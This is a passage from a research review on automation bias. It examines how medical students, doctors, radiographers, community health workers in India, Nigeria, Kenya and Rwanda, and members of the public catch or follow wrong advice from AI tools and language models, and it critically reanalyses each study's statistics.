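The most dramatic result, which also has the weakest support, comes from a preprint, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 21 clinicians and trainees each read the written records of four children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software highlighted relevant behaviours in the text and suggested a decision. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees made the right decision 0% of the time, compared with 67% for clinicians who had completed their medical training.

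The 0% is zero correct decisions out of four, and the 67% is four out of six. If the four correct decisions were distributed at random among the ten, all four would fall among the trained clinicians' six about 7% of the time. The preprint reports a statistically significant interaction between training and the correctness of the advice, but its test treats the 42 decisions as independent, even though each participant made two of them. One of the two records with a wrong suggestion also contained a sentence, left in by mistake, stating that the child had autism. Two trainees saw this record with the software's wrong suggestion, and neither made the right decision. They may have deferred to the software despite that sentence, but two people are too few to show this.

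Highlighting the evidence did not make people more doubtful of bad suggestions. Their confidence averaged 1.40 when the suggestion was wrong and 1.31 when it was right, on a scale where "confident" scores 1 and "very confident" scores 2.

### Do novices gain most and lose most?

Novices might gain the most from right advice, because they have the most to learn from it, and lose the most from wrong advice, because they can't see what is wrong with it. The four experiments partly test this. In the table, an arrow shows how a group's accuracy changed after it saw the advice. The mammogram and autism-record experiments have no baseline accuracy for the same people and cases.

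| Experiment | Group | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms (Sánchez) | Least experienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Most experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Eardrums (Hedman and colleagues) | Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| | Doctors, up to 5 years | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| | Doctors, 6–10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
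| | Doctors, 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |
| Arm X-rays (Rainey and colleagues) | Student radiographers | 44.3% → 57.3% | 59.0% → 49.4% |
| | Qualified radiographers | 50.5% → 65.2% | 68.6% → 64.3% |
| Autism records (Leroy and colleagues) | Trainees | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| | Trained clinicians | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

There is little evidence that novices gain the most from correct advice. In Sweden, it added 14 points for students and 16 for the most experienced doctors, and among radiographers the qualified group gained slightly more. Novices start with more wrong answers to correct, but they seem to accept the correction less often. Hedman and colleagues' index of how often people ignored correct advice after a wrong first answer implies that students accepted it about 48% of the time and the most experienced doctors about 60%. It seems to take knowledge to recognise good advice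 as well as bad.

The evidence that wrong advice reduces novices' accuracy the most is better but uneven. The mammogram experiment supports it clearly, and the experiments with X-rays and autism records support it weakly. The eardrum experiment supports it only if the loss is measured as a proportion. The most experienced doctors lost more percentage points than the students, but they had been right more often to begin with. Proportionally, the students lost about half of their accuracy and the most experienced doctors about a third.

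Other studies have mostly had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI output. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely and wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were unaided. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. Leroy and colleagues cite research on wound diagnosis in which certified training and a physician's experience reduced agreement with wrong advice but did not eliminate it.

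#### Would following the advice have been better?

In the Swedish experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 16 points and wrong advice lowered it by 16. If those effects held at other error rates, the advice would improve average accuracy whenever it was right more often than wrong. This is a strong argument for giving people an imperfect tool, even though they often follow its mistakes. The argument's weakness is that average accuracy gives a missed emergency the same weight as an unnecessary prescription.

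People can catch some errors and still do worse overall by checking the tool's answers. In the Swedish experiment, someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 86% of the time. Using their own judgement as well, the most experienced doctors were right 80% of the time and the students 74%. Participants as a whole gave up about four right suggestions for every wrong one they replaced with the right diagnosis. That is close to the worked example's ratio of 4.75, even though the experiment's error rate was nearly three times as high.

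The X-ray experiment came out differently because its AI was so often wrong. Accepting every AI verdict would have given an accuracy of 57%. With the AI's help, the students reached 54.3% and the qualified radiographers 64.9%, so the radiographers improved on the AI's verdicts but the students apparently did not. These comparisons are rough because each person saw only three of the examinations. They suggest, though, that a reviewer who helps when a tool is new and unreliable may lower accuracy once the tool improves, unless she learns which answers to leave alone.

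#### What images cannot show about community health workers

None of these experiments included a community health worker, and their trend from specialists through junior doctors to students is not a reliable guide to how one would perform. The Swedish students were in about their fifth year of medical school, while an ASHA has had only a few weeks of training, in different subjects and for different tasks.

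The tasks differ as well. Someone who doubts an AI's reading of an X-ray can look at the whole image again, but that won't help if she can't interpret it. The worker with the feverish baby may lack part of the evidence, but she can get it with a simple check if she thinks of it. She may do better than a student guessing at an eardrum diagnosis when the error contradicts her list of danger signs, and worse when it involves a drug that is not on her card. The image experiments also had people choose from a fixed set of diagnoses or ratings, and the wrong advice was a wrong item from that set. These experiments therefore can't show how often people would notice a missing question in eight paragraphs of fluent advice.

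### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

Far fewer experiments have planted errors in a language model's text. Of the nine primary studies on which Sánchez's review mainly relies, only one did so, and it tested only doctors. None of the nine concerned a drug dose. There is also little evidence on students. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a classroom exercise in which second-year medical students used a chatbot, and it calls research on automation bias at that stage of training limited. It is therefore unclear how nurses, students, junior doctors and specialists would compare if they all saw the same faulty draft.

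Even qualified doctors can fail to benefit from a good model. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, 50 doctors, some still in specialist training, worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources only. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. The trial did not test these explanations, and its result rests on only six cases.

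The trial with planted errors took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists Lahore University of Management Sciences as the lead sponsor. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 participants were registered doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

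Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

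Doctors who received unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the most likely diagnosis was 90.5% without planted errors and 76.1% with them, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Using the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop in scores may have been larger among those who read the faulty advice.

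This trial is the best evidence so far that faulty text from a language model can mislead qualified doctors, and that 20 hours of training does not fully protect them. It doesn't show that the training failed because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained doctors for comparison, and they might have lost 14 points or 30. No group worked without AI either, so the trial cannot show whether doctors given faulty advice did worse than they would have alone.

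Planting errors in half the cases creates further problems. If the 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, and the doctors lost nothing on the three with sound advice, they lost about 28 points on the three with faulty advice. If only 5% of cases had errors, a 28-point loss on those cases would lower the average by just 1.4 points. But the doctors may also have lost points on the sound cases, because someone who spots one bad recommendation may start to distrust the good ones. Part of the 14 points could then be under-reliance. An overall score cannot separate under-reliance from missed errors, and it does not supply the rejection rates needed to calculate d′.

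It is also unclear which way the 50% distorts the result. Frequent errors could have made the doctors more alert, in which case doctors in ordinary practice would catch fewer. But the planted errors may have been harder to spot than most of a model's own, and real patients might provide more clues than the text did. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of advice that appears while a doctor is still questioning the patient, notes that most randomised trials have used fixed written cases or structured tasks.

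The uncertainty is even greater for community health workers. The Lahore doctors had medical degrees and were choosing between diagnoses, whereas an ASHA mostly decides whether to refer a patient and may not have formed a diagnosis that a faulty answer could replace. The trial makes it hard to argue that a medical degree guarantees a safe reviewer, but it does not estimate how often a worker without one would overlook a danger sign.

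### Members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues studied the other end of the range, people who may have no medical training. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults, in which two people described the same dangerous headache and got opposite advice. Each participant imagined being the patient in a written scenario, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models produced the errors themselves, so the researchers did not control how many each person saw.

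When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, which mostly relied on internet searches or its own knowledge, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using the models. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action.

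Much of the loss came before users had any advice to judge. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information. As a result, the chatbots named a relevant condition in only 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model. In roughly half of those conversations, users left the condition off their final list.

The lists give a rough idea of how well people sorted good suggestions from bad. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right, and users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were right. If every condition they listed had come from the chatbot, users would have rejected about 44% of the wrong suggestions and 31% of the right ones, a d′ of only about 0.3. Some of the conditions must have been the users' own ideas, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Selection this close to chance would make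 human review almost useless as a safeguard.

A community health worker has advantages over these participants because she has some training, can examine the patient, and has seen other sick children. The trial also asked people to name diseases, which is harder than recognising that a baby who can't drink needs a hospital. But the participants also usually chose the wrong course of action, and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. In some of the conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, however, the user steered the chatbot away from its mistake.

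## Community health workers given wrong advice by a chatbot

In August 2024, researchers showed 61 community health workers (ASHAs) in rural Rajasthan short exchanges between an ASHA and a chatbot, and asked each woman whether she would follow the chatbot's advice. About half of the advice was deliberately wrong, and the ASHAs said they would follow 60% of the wrong advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) mainly tests whether ASHAs believe the same advice more readily in one voice than in another, but it also provides the most direct evidence on how often community health workers catch a chatbot's errors.

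### Four voices with the same advice

The women were 41 years old on average and had worked as ASHAs for 15 years. None had used an LLM chatbot before. The researchers wrote the chatbot's replies themselves and showed them as still images of a WhatsApp chat in Hindi, because a live model might have worded its answers differently for each woman.

Four chatbots presented advice in different ways. Asked when to give the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis, the neutral chatbot said to give it at birth, or within the first year if missed. The second said that 84% of ASHAs in the worker's block, her local administrative area, did this. The third attributed the advice to Radhika, an ASHA nearby, and the fourth to Health Department guidelines. Each chatbot had a matching picture, such as a plain robot or the department's emblem.

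Each ASHA first compared the chatbots in pairs and chose the one she preferred. She then made four decisions about whether to follow a reply. Two involved clear questions with a fixed answer, such as the timing of a vaccine. The other two involved ambiguous questions, where her training gave an answer but local circumstances made it hard to carry out. In one, a mother wanted to give birth in a health facility but her family resisted. The right advice was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice was to stop. Each ASHA saw two of the voices with clear questions and the other two with ambiguous ones. After an interview of about 25 minutes, the researchers told her that some of the replies had been false.

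### How much wrong advice the ASHAs accepted

The table shows how many replies the ASHAs said they would follow. The counts were calculated from the percentages that Wadhwa and colleagues report.

| Voice | Clear question, right advice | Clear question, wrong advice | Ambiguous question, right advice | Ambiguous question, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 18 (55.6%) | 12 of 14 (85.7%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) |
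| What other ASHAs do | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) |
| A peer's story | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 18 of 20 (90.0%) | 15 of 16 (93.8%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Health department | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 1 of 11 (9.1%) | 16 of 18 (88.9%) | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |
| All voices | 50 of 59 (84.7%) | 37 of 63 (58.7%) | 53 of 62 (85.5%) | 37 of 60 (61.7%) |

Overall, the ASHAs rejected 40% of the wrong advice and 15% of the right advice, so they could tell the two apart, but not well (d′ of about 0.8). If 5% of a chatbot's advice were wrong, their checking would break even if following wrong advice did about seven times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

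On clear questions, the odds of an ASHA following advice were 3.90 times as high when it was right as when it was wrong (95% confidence interval 1.68 to 9.06). ASHAs accepted wrong advice more often with the peer's story than with the neutral voice (p = 0.025), and less often with the official voice (p = 0.030). The official voice also widened the gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice (p = 0.040). With the peer's story, they followed wrong advice more often than right advice, but the change in the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.095).

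Wadhwa and colleagues print the same coefficients and p values for the ambiguous questions as for the clear ones. This looks like a mistake, since the figures match only the counts for the clear questions, and an ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate for a voice whose wrong advice everyone accepted. Fisher's exact test on the counts in the table still shows a difference from the neutral voice, with p values of about 0.002 for the peer's story and 0.014 for the health department. The test treats every answer as independent, though a few pairs of answers came from the same woman.

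The paper's claim that ambiguity made the ASHAs worse at telling right advice from wrong has much less support. They accepted 37 of 63 wrong replies to clear questions and 37 of 60 to ambiguous ones. The clearest change was in the voice that described what other ASHAs do, where they accepted 8 of 14 wrong replies to clear questions and 12 of 15 to ambiguous ones, but these numbers are very small.

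### Why a peer's story was welcome and the official voice was not

The ASHAs chose the peer's story in 53 of the 61 comparisons that included it, and chose the health department's voice only 11 times. Many said they usually ask another ASHA first, because the supervisor may be several kilometres away and the phone network is poor. They also worried about being judged. After one woman entered 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100, her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 other ASHAs, and she stopped asking about her mistakes. Another woman said the official chatbot seemed to be "checking me instead of helping me".

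ASHAs were used to trusting their colleagues, and this misled some of them when a reply cited a colleague the researchers had invented. One ASHA was unsure of the right answer but believed the reply because it said another ASHA did the same. Another read that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but the reply said that an ASHA at her own health centre had given the same advice, so she thought "maybe it was some new update I hadn't been trained on". A child whose ASHA followed that advice would stay unprotected against measles.

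Wadhwa and colleagues do not consider this trust irrational. An experienced colleague often knows better than a distant official which advice a family will accept, and she is accountable to her neighbours if she is wrong. A chatbot can imitate how she speaks, but it is not accountable to anyone.

The official wording reminded several ASHAs of their training, and they compared the advice with it. "I slowed down and compared," one said. "That's how I saw the mistake." Another said the wording reminded her to keep encouraging a family to choose a hospital birth even when she expected them to refuse.

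The experiment can't rule out another explanation, because changing the voice also changed the claim itself. An ASHA who remembers her training can recognise that "According to the guidelines, ASHAs should not insist" is false. But "An ASHA at your health centre stopped counselling" could easily be true, and she can't check it on the spot, so she may have accepted it as a plausible account of what someone did.

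If this is the reason, an official voice would help only when the worker has learned the relevant guideline, and it might do harm when she hasn't. For example, she could be more likely to accept a tenfold dose of a drug that is not on her card if the advice carried the health department's name. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the examples that Wadhwa and colleagues describe concern vaccination, breastfeeding and family resistance, rather than drug doses or danger signs.

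The interviews also only partly explain why workers accepted the chatbot's advice. One woman said of the peer's story, "I didn't stop to think. It was just a quick yes," but she was describing advice that matched what she already did every day. That can explain why workers quickly accepted right advice, but not why they said yes to 18 of 20 wrong replies to clear questions.

Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the chatbot use the friendly voice for general learning, and use an official voice and cite the guideline when a worker asks about a dose or a referral. They also propose combining the two voices in one message. They tested neither idea, and the official voice may lose its effect after workers have seen it every day for months.

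### What a yes to a researcher can show

Most health chatbots don't attribute their advice to a named colleague, so the neutral voice is probably the best guide to ordinary use. The ASHAs accepted 18 of its 33 wrong replies, or 55%, but with so few replies the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. They accepted 2 of the official voice's 25 wrong replies, which is compatible with a true rate of 2% to 25%. There were also only five questions of each type, and by chance they weren't spread perfectly evenly across the voices, so the official voice may have had more of the easy-to-spot errors.

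Politeness towards the researchers may have raised acceptance. An ASHA sitting alone with a visitor from a research institute may feel it is rude to reject the visitor's chatbot. The visitors also worked with Khushi Baby, a non-profit that trains health workers in the area and was paying these ASHAs for a separate project. Wadhwa and colleagues argue that politeness affects a yes-or-no decision less than a rating of trust, but the ASHAs were still giving their decisions to an interviewer, about an imaginary case. Politeness can't easily explain why the same women rejected nearly all the wrong advice in the official voice, so it is more likely to have raised acceptance overall than to have caused the differences between voices.

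Other features of the test may have made errors easier to catch than they would be at work. The interviewer asked about each reply, which encouraged the ASHA to think about it. The wrong replies were also short and directly contradicted her training, whereas many of a real model's errors are omissions. But an ASHA with a sick child in front of her has more reason to be careful, and can examine the child or phone someone before she decides.

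The workers were also experienced. Those with more experience and education tended to follow wrong advice less often, but the differences were not statistically significant. One veteran was sure she would catch a wrong instruction on these topics even if it came from a nurse-midwife. The sample is too small to show whether such confidence is justified, or how a newly trained ASHA would do.

### Earlier beliefs that AI is infallible

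Okolo and colleagues studied how Indian community health workers understood AI before chatbots based on language models became common. According to Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), the first study, published in 2021, found that ASHAs knew little about AI, were fairly open to using it, and often assumed that its output could not be wrong. In a second study, published in 2024, many workers misread simple visual explanations of an AI's diagnostic predictions. Wadhwa and colleagues add that workers valued AI output partly because it lent authority to their own advice to patients.

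The Rajasthan ASHAs rejected 15 of the neutral robot's 33 wrong replies, so they did not treat the chatbot as infallible. Opinions may have changed since the earlier research, but the earlier tools also made diagnoses, which ASHAs are less able to check than vaccine timing. The older findings may still apply to questions outside an ASHA's training.

Workers may also use a chatbot for purposes its designers did not intend. Sehgal and colleagues let 20 ASHAs in southern Rajasthan try a chatbot built for practising conversations about family planning. Several wanted to ask it for clinical information or play its audio to a patient's relatives. If it gave a wrong answer, the relatives might hear it directly, and the worker might appear to endorse it.

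### Doctors, nurses and CHEWs in Lagos

*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Moosa, Malumi and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, describes a study in Lagos, Nigeria, that is unusual because it gave three cadres of health worker the same model and the same questions. Twelve doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers (CHEWs) answered 15 questions from women about pregnancy, newborn care, family planning and sexually transmitted infections. Each worker answered every question once with their usual resources and once with ChatGPT-3.5, for a total of 1,080 answers. Three physicians and a nurse scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which ones had involved ChatGPT.

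The table gives the median scores without and with ChatGPT. The last two rows are average ratings from a survey taken afterwards, in which 1 meant strong disagreement and 5 meant strong agreement.

| Measure | CHEWs | Nurses | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Safety | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Completeness | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Empathy | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
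| Fit with local context | 3 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Overall preference | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| "I sometimes disagreed" with ChatGPT | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.67 |
| Trusts usual resources more than ChatGPT | 2.17 | 2.25 | 3.50 |

With ChatGPT's help, the CHEWs and nurses scored nearly as well as the doctors. This is a good reason to give them the tool, although part of the gain may have come from answering the same questions twice, and Moosa and colleagues acknowledge this possible source of bias. The answers written with ChatGPT were also 60% longer on average, which may have raised their completeness scores. The CHEWs' median scores rose on four of the six measures, but not on accuracy or safety. A median can stay at 4 even if a few answers become much better or much worse.

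The CHEWs also reported the least disagreement with ChatGPT, even though they rated the questions as harder than the doctors did. They may have had little to disagree with, or they may have missed mistakes that the doctors noticed. The doctors may have been more sceptical because five of the 12 had used a language model for medical purposes before, compared with one of the CHEWs.

The study cannot show which explanation is right, because the researchers did not plant any errors and report no separate scores for ChatGPT's own replies. A mistake in a CHEW's final answer could have come from ChatGPT or from her, and if the answer had no mistakes, ChatGPT may not have made any for her to catch. The researchers could have found out which explanation is right by saving each reply, marking its errors and checking which of them remained in the CHEW's answer.

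Patients may believe such errors if workers pass them on. Eight people without clinical training, all members of the health-coaching service that ran the study, compared some of the answers in pairs. They found the version written with ChatGPT more trustworthy in about 60% of comparisons overall and in 70% of those involving CHEWs.

### The Rwandan evaluation

*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a larger study in Rwanda, which compares community health workers' decisions with a model's in real consultations. The researchers planned to collect 800 recordings, half from a district where workers follow a decision tree on a smartphone and half from one where they use paper. Software translates each conversation from Kinyarwanda into English. GPT-4 receives the transcript without the worker's decision and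 produces its own referral decision, five possible diagnoses and a management plan.

The main outcome is how often the worker and the model each make an appropriate referral decision. Panels of three general practitioners judge this from the transcript of the first visit, then again after follow-up at 5 or 14 days, when they know whether the patient recovered. They also score the model's diagnoses and plans, including omissions and possible harm.

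The workers never use the model's output to care for the patient, so the study cannot measure how often they would catch its errors. It could still show how often they would have a chance to catch one, because it records cases where the model was wrong and the worker's own decision was right.

The protocol's planning figures are about 91% accuracy for the best models and 73% for the workers. The workers' figure is borrowed from general practitioners in Rutunda and colleagues' benchmark. At those rates, the model would be wrong in roughly 90 of 1,000 consultations, and the worker would be right in about 66 of those if their mistakes were unrelated. The real number would probably be lower, because difficult cases are likely to mislead both.

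The recordings also cover only what the worker thought to ask, so the panel may approve a decision to keep a feverish baby at home when nobody asked whether she could drink. The judgement after follow-up can reveal some of these cases. But the study excludes patients who need emergency care, so it will provide little evidence about the most obvious danger signs.

Menon and colleagues began collecting data in July 2025 and expected results by December, but none appear to have come out by early October 2026. *Assessing the Potential Utility of Large Language Models* (2025), a summary from PATH, the global health organisation involved in the study, says the results will help decide whether a trial with an actual intervention is needed. PATH has also planned a study in Nigeria, *CHEWA* (2025), that would give CHEWs a voice assistant based on a language model to use in their daily work, where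 they could act on its advice.

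## Two clinic trials in Nigeria and Kenya: did health workers sort good advice from bad?

The ASHAs in Rajasthan judged short replies about imaginary patients. In two trials in 2025, health workers used a live model while seeing real patients. One trial took place in Kano, in northern Nigeria, with CHEWs, and the other in and around Nairobi, Kenya, with clinical officers. The models made the errors themselves; the researchers didn't plant any. Physicians later judged the advice or the care plans that resulted from it.

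### Kano: a care plan before and after the model's comments

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 21 community health extension workers (CHEWs) and 660 patients at two private clinics. After examining each patient, a CHEW wrote a note with her diagnosis and plan, and a language model gave a second opinion. The model was instructed to respond like a supervising physician, be brief, and suggest only tests the clinic could run. The CHEW then wrote a second version of her note. The researchers had warned the CHEWs that the comments could be wrong and had trained them to adopt only advice they agreed with.

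A physician then saw the patient from scratch and gave the actual treatment, so nobody's care depended on the CHEW or the model. The same physician rated both versions of the CHEW's note, usually that evening or the next day, without knowing which one came after the model's comments. Most reviews of medical AI rely on doctors who only read the record, but these physicians had met the patient, so they could recognise facts that the CHEW had missed or left out. At first, a software error always showed them the unassisted version before the assisted one, so the blinded ratings come only from later visits (450 in most analyses).

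The CHEWs changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients in response to the comments, the diagnosis for 41% and the tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they said that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians saw almost no difference in the plans. They judged 64% less than completely appropriate before the comments, and the share afterwards was only 0.9 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval roughly 4 points lower to 2 points higher).

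Some details of the plans improved. Before the comments, 38% of plans lacked a medicine the patient needed and 41% lacked care instructions, and each figure fell by just over two percentage points. But tests that the physicians considered useless rose from about 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The share of plans in the most harmful category fell from 2.9% to about 2%, though chance could explain that drop.

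### Which advice the CHEWs followed

The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient, and the CHEWs made about a third of them. To find out whether they chose the better ones, Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 label each suggestion by whether it would move the CHEW's plan closer to the physician's or further from it. They also had GPT-5 compare the two versions of the note to determine whether the CHEW had followed each suggestion.

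The table gives the average number of suggestions offered and followed per patient. Dividing the number followed by the number offered gives the percentages, which are used to calculate d′, the measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong.

| Type of suggestion | Towards the physician's plan | Away from the physician's plan | Direction unclear | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.739 of 1.980 (37%) | 0.444 of 1.324 (34%) | 0.087 of 0.453 (19%) | 0.10 |
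| Prescriptions | 0.252 of 0.488 (52%) | 0.150 of 0.429 (35%) | 0.027 of 0.056 (48%) | 0.43 |
| Laboratory tests | 0.178 of 0.369 (48%) | 0.219 of 0.486 (45%) | 0.014 of 0.065 (22%) | 0.08 |
| General advice | 0.122 of 0.362 (34%) | 0.018 of 0.157 (11%) | 0.021 of 0.117 (18%) | 0.78 |
| History and examination | 0.178 of 0.733 (24%) | 0.050 of 0.219 (23%) | 0.023 of 0.210 (11%) | 0.05 |

Overall, the CHEWs did little better than someone who followed a third of the suggestions at random. They rejected 66% of the suggestions that led away from the physician's plan and 63% of those that led towards it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The ASHAs in Rajasthan rejected less of the wrong advice (40%), but also far less of the right advice (15%).

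The CHEWs were best at judging general advice, such as telling a patient to drink plenty of fluids. This fits their training, which focuses on community outreach and basic care, but the result rests on only about 100 suggestions that led away from the physician's plan, of which they followed about 12. They had some success with prescriptions and almost none with laboratory tests. The model also did worst on tests, where more of its suggestions led away from the physician's plan than towards it.

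### Problems with the yardstick

These figures depend on GPT-5's labels, and Abaluck and colleagues do not report any human check of them. Random labelling mistakes would make the CHEWs look worse at telling good advice from bad than they were. Suppose the CHEWs followed 45% of good suggestions and 25% of bad ones, but a quarter of the suggestions under each label were mislabelled. The measured rates would then be 40% and 30%, half the true gap.

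The physician's plan is also an imperfect standard, because two competent doctors can treat the same patient differently. Academic physicians from Kano reviewed the on-site physicians' work for 59 of the patients and reported serious errors in only two cases, so the standard was probably sound for most treatment, but it was weaker for tests. The research team offered tests to patients with symptoms of malaria, anaemia or urinary tract infection. The physicians had ordered an anaemia test for four of the 49 patients who turned out to have anaemia, and a urine test for three of the 15 with signs of an infection. If the model suggested a test for one of the others, GPT-5 would have counted that good advice as a step in the wrong direction.

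Community health extension workers (CHEWs) probably didn't often sort good advice from bad among the suggestions they followed. After the model's comments, they added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and just one of each was positive. The 3.7% positive rate for anaemia was well below the 11% that the research team found by testing anyone with a relevant symptom. The model's advice on malaria was more useful. CHEWs had planned tests for 300 patients who did not have malaria, and that number fell to 278 after the comments.

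A low d′ in Kano therefore doesn't mean that CHEWs are worse at catching errors than ASHAs, who have far less training. The wrong replies in Rajasthan contradicted what the ASHAs had learned. A suggestion in Kano could lead away from the physician's plan and still be reasonable, so a CHEW would have had no grounds to reject it.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) had proposed a more direct test in their analysis plan, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* Three doctors would read the model's comments, record any mistakes, and judge whether the CHEW's second plan was worse because she had followed them. This would have measured how often CHEWs caught real errors, without relying on GPT-5 or on agreement with another plan. The 2026 paper reports no results from this review.

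### Errors that workers noticed but did not report

After each visit, the CHEWs could report that the model had made an error. They did so in 0.5% of visits, about three of 642. But when they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered agreed that the model's comments had contained errors.

Abaluck and colleagues suggest that paperwork may explain the gap, since a CHEW who reported an error also had to describe it. With a patient waiting, it is easier to ignore a bad suggestion and answer "no". Some CHEWs may also have noticed that something was wrong without being sure enough to put it in writing. A health programme that judged its chatbot by workers' error reports would have concluded that this model was almost never wrong. At the end, 17 of 19 CHEWs said they trusted the model's advice.

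A CHEW could also misapply good advice. In one case, the model advised confirming malaria with a rapid test before starting treatment, but the CHEW removed the test from her plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the treatment would have been right by luck. With another patient, the same mistake could have led to an unnecessary drug and a missed illness. A reviewer who checked only the model's text would have missed the CHEW's mistake.

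### The same plans with a physician's findings

A model's advice can be poor because the worker's note leaves out something important, such as whether a baby can drink. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much this mattered by rerunning the model with the physician's account of each patient's symptoms and examination, combined with the CHEW's original diagnosis and plan.

The model gave better advice about tests when it received the physician's findings. Suggestions that led towards the physician's choice of tests rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that led away from it fell from 0.49 to 0.42. The model's advice on prescriptions hardly changed. Across all types of advice, it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

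Missing facts therefore explain only part of the problem. The physician's notes may also have been incomplete, or the model may have drawn different conclusions from the same findings. Taking a fuller history would help a CHEW somewhat, but she would still need to judge the model's advice.

### Why two groups of doctors disagreed

Two academic physicians also rated the CHEWs' plans for each of the 59 patients, and by their ratings the model helped much more than it did by the on-site physicians' ratings. The academic physicians found an error in 63% of the plans written without the model, and its comments lowered that share by 16 points. The on-site physicians had found errors in 93% of the unassisted plans for the same patients, and by their ratings the comments changed that share by less than four points, which could be chance. These patients were not typical, because the researchers had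 selected cases in which the on-site physician saw serious harm in the first plan or a large difference between the two versions.

Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model's instructions described high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease, but the first item in the paper's sample reply is a reading of 163/107 in a patient with a joint problem. The academic physicians, who had more training and may have had a better sense of the long-term danger, gave the CHEWs more credit for acting on such comments than the on-site physicians did. But the on-site physicians had talked to the patients, and may have doubted that someone who came in with a sore leg would keep taking blood pressure tablets.

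Abaluck and colleagues do not settle who was right. The disagreement matters outside Kano because most evidence that language models help less-trained workers comes from experts who read written answers. A model can easily make a note more thorough, but a reader who never met the patient cannot tell whether the additions suit that patient. The Lagos scores, which rose when CHEWs and nurses used ChatGPT, have the same weakness.

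### Nairobi: alerts for clinical officers

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult, a tool that affected real treatment. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use it and 51 to work without it at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network. As an officer fills in the patient's record, GPT-4o reads the entries and shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one.

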